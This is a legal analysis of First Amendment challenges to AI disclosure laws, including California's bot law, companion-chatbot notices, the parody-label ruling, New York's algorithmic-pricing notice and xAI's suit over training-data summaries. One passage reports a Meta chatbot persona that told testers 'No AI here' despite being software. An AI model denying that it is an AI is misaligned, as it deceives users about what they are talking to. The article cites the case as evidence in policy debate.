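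California's evidence for requiring disclosure is mixed. In 2018 the Senate committee cited an estimate that up to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, and an Oxford study finding that automated pro-Trump accounts had overwhelmed pro-Clinton ones by five to one before the 2016 election. These figures are evidence that bots were common, but not that they fooled people or that a label would have helped. In 2025 the Assembly committee cited more relevant evidence, a study of 1,000 people in which most could not distinguish bot posts from human ones.

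### How close SB 1001 comes to fraud law

In Riley, Justice Brennan wrote that North Carolina could enforce its fraud laws instead of compelling fundraisers to make disclosures. A challenger to SB 1001, California's bot disclosure law, will argue that California should do the same. But SB 1001 already resembles a fraud law because it applies only to people who use bots with intent to mislead. Even Justice Scalia, who objected to the majority's suggestion that states could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status, accepted that states could punish deliberate deception.

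The resemblance depends on how a court reads the statute. Williams, who had signed EFF's letter in May, later defended the enacted law in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay as a possible template for narrowly tailored regulation. But she acknowledged that the text does not make clear whether it contains one intent requirement or two.

Suppose a retailer has its bot pose as a human sales clerk named Dana. Dana accurately tells a customer that a pair of running shoes costs $90 and is available in size nine. If the statute requires two deceptions, one about the bot's identity and another about what it says, the retailer has not violated it. If Dana adds "I ran a marathon in these", the retailer has misled the customer about both.

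The text better supports the two-deception reading, since it mentions "artificial identity" and "the content of the communication" separately. Under that reading, the law is easier to defend but covers fewer bots, and it would not help a consumer who only wants to know whether Dana is a person.

Even then, the state would have less to prove than Illinois did in *Telemarketing Associates*. SB 1001 doesn't require the state to show that the lie succeeded or concerned something material, or to meet the high standard of clear and convincing evidence. A court worried about honest speakers could read some of those safeguards into the law, at least for political speech.

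### Anonymous speakers

Enforcing a bot disclosure law might reveal who owns an account, even though the required notice does not name the owner. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticizing a local politician, who suspects it is a bot and complains to a prosecutor. If a person is writing the posts, the obvious way to end the investigation is to come forward, which means giving up anonymity.

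The Supreme Court protected anonymous political speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), striking down an Ohio law that required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court upheld federal disclaimer and disclosure rules for campaign advertisements because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate. A bot notice requires less disclosure than either law did. *I Smell a Bot* describes it as revealing that a speaker is automated without identifying who controls it.

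That comparison answers a challenge to the notice but not to an investigation. SB 1001 reduces the risk by dropping the platforms' duty to investigate every report and by requiring prosecutors to prove intent. Lamo and Calo thought that narrow laws like this would probably be constitutional as written, but that officials could apply them unconstitutionally. In 2019 they took some comfort in a person's ability to prove she was human by holding a conversation. Chatbots can now do that too, so she may have little proof to offer except her name. A court could reduce this danger without striking down the statute by requiring strong evidence of automation and deceit before a prosecutor can demand the account holder's identity.

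### Three bots

The *Riley* argument is weakest in Dana's case. Her pitch is commercial speech because it proposes a sale. The marathon story is misleading commercial speech, which the government can ban. A requirement to disclose that Dana is a bot should easily qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test. Lamo and Calo compare such a notice to the Federal Trade Commission's rule that influencers disclose when a company is paying them.

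Suppose a campaign runs an account in the name of a Fresno nurse who does not exist. The account urges people to vote against a hospital bond and says that "my ward" will close if it passes. This is political speech and nothing is being sold, so the more lenient test for commercial speech would not apply. Requiring the account to say that it is a bot would also resemble Brennan's example of requiring a candidate's supporters to mention his travel budget, since the government would be inserting a fact that listeners may hold against the speaker.

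But the nurse is a lie told to win votes, and the operator could remove it instead of adding a notice. Courts have also long accepted disclaimers on election advertising. If the state has to prove that the campaign invented the nurse to deceive voters, it should have a good chance even under strict scrutiny. The two-deception reading would exclude an account that merely uses a human-sounding name and makes honest arguments against the bond, and a court would have good reason to adopt that reading to avoid a constitutional problem.

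The weakest part of the state's case for labeling political bots is the claim that labels work. Lamo and Calo note that much of the harm comes from the number of bots, as when thousands of accounts push a hashtag until a platform lists it as popular. Labeled accounts can do that too. Williams adds that foreign operators beyond the reach of U.S. law will probably ignore it. Strict scrutiny requires a close match between a law and its purpose, so California would do better to defend SB 1001 as protection against individual lies than as a way to stop manufactured popularity.

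The third bot is a work of art. Lamo and Calo's example is @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts ideas for magical stories and may or may not be automated. If the audience's doubt is part of the work, a label removes it. *Riley* applies fully because the required words change the message itself. It is also hard to see what interest the state has in telling the audience whether the account is automated.

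SB 1001 does not apply to this artist unless she is trying to make a sale or influence a vote. If she sells prints through the account, the state could argue that the pretense serves a commercial purpose. It would still have to show that she meant to deceive buyers about the content of what she told them, and uncertainty that the audience knowingly enjoys seems unlikely to count as that kind of deception.

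### Notices with no intent requirement

At least six states enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Several newer laws apply when people are likely to be misled, even if the operator didn't intend to mislead them. Maine's law covers chatbots used in trade and commerce. California's SB 243 and a Washington law passed in 2026 cover companion chatbots, software that people talk to for company.

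Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that the law requires operators to notify users that they are talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* says that the disclosure duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and that injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1001 does not give them a right to sue.

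California's AB 410, the bill the Assembly committee analyzed, would have replaced SB 1001's intent requirement with a duty to disclose in a bot's first message, whatever the subject, and to answer truthfully when someone asked whether the bot was human. As amended, the bill covered autonomous bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but it stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

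EFF objected that an across-the-board requirement served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The Assembly committee called both points "debatable". It argued that in almost any setting, people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, and that a bot could discuss anything after the notice. It also quoted a 2018 ruling in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, said that courts review disclosure requirements leniently and "routinely" uphold them.

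The Second Circuit case is weaker authority than it looks because it concerned charities that had to give New York a confidential list of major donors, not words a speaker had to say to an audience. The Supreme Court also struck down California's similar demand in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

Laws without an intent requirement are more vulnerable to challenge because they impose a duty on operators who have deceived nobody, which Scalia objected to in *Riley*. How much more vulnerable they are depends on what they cover. Maine's law should be fairly safe, because a business talking to customers is usually engaged in commercial speech and *Zauderer* did not require Ohio to prove that the lawyer meant to mislead anyone. A law like AB 410 would cover the artist and the fictional nurse, even if all her arguments were honest, and would be vulnerable at least in those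 applications.

Companion chatbots are harder to classify. The company is selling a product, and "this is software" is a plain fact about that product. But the conversation is not an advertisement, and a user may have deliberately chosen to talk to a fictional character. An operator could argue that the notice interrupts a story, much as the required percentage disclosure in *Riley* interrupted a charity's appeal.

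A state can best defend such a requirement with evidence that users are being misled. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites tests by *Wired* magazine in which a Meta chatbot playing a chef insisted that there was "No AI here". Meta had put an AI label under the character's picture and said that it also notified users when a chat began. The bot's denial shows why a truthful answer matters, but operators can argue that the label had already informed users.

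States also need to be careful about how they describe the purpose of these notices. One supporter of AB 410, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said that the disclosure "aims to interrupt the immersion of user interactions". Correcting a user's mistake about a product fits *Zauderer* well. But if the goal is to interrupt the immersion of a user who already knows that the companion is software, a judge would probably ask for much stronger proof that the notice prevents harm.

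## How have courts ruled on AI labels and AI transparency mandates?

Federal trial courts have ruled on several requirements similar to the bot notice. A California judge struck down a required label for AI-altered election parody, a New York judge upheld a required notice about prices set by algorithm, and another California judge refused to block a law that makes AI developers describe their training data. Each judge applied a different test, mostly because the first requirement applied to a political joke, the second to a price, and the third to a product that a company offers the public.

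### The parody label

California's AB 2839 (2024) prohibited "materially deceptive" election content, meaning audio or visual media intentionally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. It covered, for example, a fake clip reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Any recipient could sue, even over a repost. The law exempted parody only if it carried an AI content label, a notice that AI or other digital tools had made or altered it. The label had to state that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in text at least as large as the largest other text on the screen.

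Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", had made a mock campaign advertisement in which AI reproduced Kamala Harris's voice. He, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, and others challenged AB 2839. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them and barred the state from enforcing the law against them.

California compared the label to disclaimers on campaign advertisements, which courts review less strictly. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, citing *Riley* on compelled statements of fact and *NIFLA* on compelled notices. He quoted *Riley*'s presumption that speakers know better than the government what to say and how to say it, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The presumption fits satire well, because a parody often works by letting the audience discover that it is fake.

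He also found the size rule too burdensome because the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen. He cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision against a San Francisco warning that took up 20% of an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit held that an undue burden is enough to invalidate a disclosure requirement, even if the disclosure is accurate and uncontroversial, so the size rule would probably have failed under *Zauderer* too.

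The state asked Mendez to delete the size rule and keep the label. He refused because the remaining law would have required labels from humorists but not from people who set out to fool voters. A legislature could meet that objection by requiring labels on all deceptive election media, but under *Riley* it would still have to justify applying the rule to parodists.

The broader ban failed as well. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that allegedly imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote. But the state could use defamation law, or pass a narrower law against lies about when and where to vote. It could also rely on fact-checking, including X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that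 fact-checking tools were scalable and already in use, but that does not show that corrections reach voters before an election. This gap in the evidence weakened California's case, as a thin record had weakened North Carolina's in *Riley*.

In related litigation before the Ninth Circuit, Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in March objecting to rules that would push large platforms to take down election content.

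### The pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies when a business uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price. The business must display this sentence with the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The algorithm does not have to involve AI. The law exempts insurers, some financial institutions and certain subscription discounts. It also does not count location data as personal data when a ride-hailing company uses it to calculate a fare from distance and time.

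The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, and in October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled for the state in *National Retail Federation v. James*. Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and held that the retailers had not plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* reprints much of the opinion.

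Rakoff found the sentence purely factual because the law requires it only when it is true. The retailers answered that a true sentence can mislead, and cited the Ninth Circuit's decision on a warning about the weedkiller glyphosate. That warning used "known" in a legal sense that ordinary readers would not recognize. Rakoff found no such problem with "algorithm" or "personal data", and he dismissed as speculation the retailers' claim that shoppers would feel exploited.

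The retailers also relied on *NIFLA*, arguing that algorithms and AI are controversial. Rakoff replied that these topics are hardly more controversial than abortion, and that the Second Circuit had recently used *Zauderer* to uphold a disclosure law that directly addressed abortion. Even if people disagree about regulating algorithmic pricing, nobody disputes that a particular store uses it. Rakoff focused mainly on the fact being disclosed rather than on its topic, as Justice Thomas had done with California's notice in *NIFLA*. Rakoff's approach leaves far more room for AI disclosures, since almost everything about AI is now publicly debated.

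Finally, the retailers argued that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to deceptive advertising. Rakoff read it to cover any undisclosed information material to consumers. He added that the notice does reduce confusion, because shoppers may not realize that other people see different prices.

The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit (No. 25-2818). Their narrow reading of *Zauderer* faces an obstacle there because that court has already applied the test to calorie counts on restaurant menus. They may do better arguing that the notice misleads. If a grocery app offers a regular customer a $12 bag of coffee for $9 because she buys it every week, she may well conclude from the notice that the store has used her data to charge her more. The retailers can argue that how shoppers react is a question of fact, and that Rakoff should have let them gather evidence before ruling against them.

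New York has a good answer to the retailers, because a store can print "You're saving $3" beside the notice. The notice also describes the sale at hand, while the fundraiser in *Riley* had to describe other transactions. *Riley*'s rule for commercial speech intertwined with advocacy doesn't help the retailers much either, since a price on a bag of coffee involves no advocacy.

### Training-data summaries

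Since January 1, 2026, California's AI transparency mandate, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The summary must address 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for free systems or small developers.

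Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI cited both *Riley* and *NIFLA* and argued that strict scrutiny applies because the law compels speech based on content and viewpoint. It also claimed that the law is vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. xAI argued that consumers want to know how well a model performs, and that only competitors would study its datasets.

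Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his main reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, although they don't propose a sale, because they help people choose among AI products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. Judge Koh had taken a similarly broad view of commercial speech in *Stolfi*, which involved drug-price reports.

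xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence what Grok tells its users, and it pointed to a statement about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that the phrase came from a labor group that supported the bill. The statute itself gave no sign of a plan to censor models. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid a model they suspect of political bias, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

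This classification meant that neither strict scrutiny nor *Riley* applied. It is more convincing for some of the 12 topics than for others. Whether a company licensed a dataset is a plain fact about how it made its product. Explaining how a dataset "furthers the intended purpose" of a system takes more judgment, though far less than the definitions of hate speech at issue in *X Corp.* The commercial classification would also fit poorly if a hobbyist gave a model away. But xAI's First Amendment claim concerns only how the law applies to xAI, so the court didn't have to consider hobbyists.

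Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries would satisfy *Zauderer*, the commercial-speech test that xAI itself had proposed. He nevertheless applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Five months earlier, Rakoff had faced the same uncertainty and applied *Zauderer*.

Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal rejected the idea that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought evidence might show that they were of little help or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. To have the law blocked before trial, though, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and it had not done that. His ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for transparency mandates than the outcome suggests.

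### The appeal over AB 2013

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company wants strict scrutiny. It had already attacked the Ninth Circuit's view of commercial speech in March, when xAI (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take up the Oregon drug-price case and quoted *NIFLA*'s warning against creating new categories of less protected speech. If the justices take that case and confine commercial speech to advertising, they will remove the basis of Bernal's ruling.

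California answered in July that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and claimed "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, filed a supporting brief, which it summarizes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The brief argued for relaxed review of laws that spread accurate information about commercial products and saw no undue burden on xAI. This position is notable for an organization that exists to defend the First Amendment. It rests on the interest of listeners, as Justice White's opinion in *Zauderer* did.

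The hardest question is how much detail the law requires. California says that high-level descriptions are enough and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The posted summaries that Popular AI describes are very general. OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, partnerships and user information, and xAI's also names only broad categories.

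These summaries help California show that the burden is light but make it harder to show that consumers benefit. An illustrator who reads that a company used "public internet data" still doesn't know whether it used her drawings. If the state demands more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI's trade-secret argument gets stronger. A modest benefit would probably be enough under *Zauderer* but might not be under *Central Hudson*, so the choice of test could decide the case.

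The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the statute's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court, but developers still have to post their summaries.

The judges could rule differently on different topics. In November, another Ninth Circuit ruling temporarily blocked California's requirements that companies report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy.

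### Labels that remain untested

No court appears to have ruled on a general AI labeling law, one that covers content on any subject. The leading example of such a law is California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 (2024), which the legislature later delayed until August 2, 2026. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed data in the images, video and audio their systems produce, recording the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free tool for reading this data and give users the option of adding a visible label.

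Suppose an artist uses one of these systems to make a poster opposing a stadium tax. If the state made her print "AI-generated" across it, the case would closely resemble *Riley*. She would have to put the government's words into a political message, every viewer would read them, and some would take the poster less seriously. The label would give them no information about the tax. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, as Mendez did in *Kohls*, even if the label were small.

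Embedded data doesn't change how her poster looks. A viewer who wants to know its origin can check, much as a donor could look up the financial forms that Brennan suggested North Carolina publish. A training-data notice on the developer's website is even less like the disclosure in *Riley*, because it never accompanies her message. In both cases, the law requires the developer to disclose facts about its own product.

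A challenger would answer that speech is compelled whether or not it interrupts anything. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny even though the reports went to a state agency. The challenger would add that embedded data is part of the artist's own file and that she may not be able to remove it. Her audience could also see an AI notice, because a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect such data and tell users about it starting in January 2027.

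The last point is the strongest, but it helps the platforms more than the artist because a notice that a platform displays beside her poster is not part of what she says. *X Corp.* is easier to distinguish because a version number or creation time expresses no opinion.

If embedded data works, it also gives challengers a new argument against mandatory visible labels, because the state would have a less restrictive way to inform the same viewers.

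New York requires a visible label in a narrower setting, advertising. Under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose a "synthetic performer", a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't a recognizable person. The requirement applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the figure is synthetic. Fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. The law exempts audio advertisements, as well as advertisements for films, games and similar works if the work itself uses the performer in the same way.

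Here the label appears inside the speaker's message, but the message is an advertisement. If a mattress company shows an AI-generated woman waking up refreshed, *Riley* offers it little protection, and Rakoff's reading of *Zauderer* would favor the state. The company could reply that viewers already assume the woman is an actor, so learning that she is software tells them nothing about the mattress. Rakoff and Bernal both recognized that consumers' curiosity is generally not enough to justify compelling speech. New York's case is therefore stronger when the figure seems to give a testimonial, because software cannot have used the mattress, and weaker if the state's main aim is to protect actors' jobs.

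### The federal executive order

President Donald Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The department set up the task force in January 2026.

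The order called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, so it did not reject disclosure itself. A national standard would face the same First Amendment tests as a state law, because *Riley*, which involved a North Carolina law, also binds the federal government.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute or settle what the First Amendment means, and AB 2013 remains in force. However, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's separate challenge to a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude images. That law bans a use of AI and does not require disclosure, so a ruling on it may have little bearing on labels or training-data summaries.
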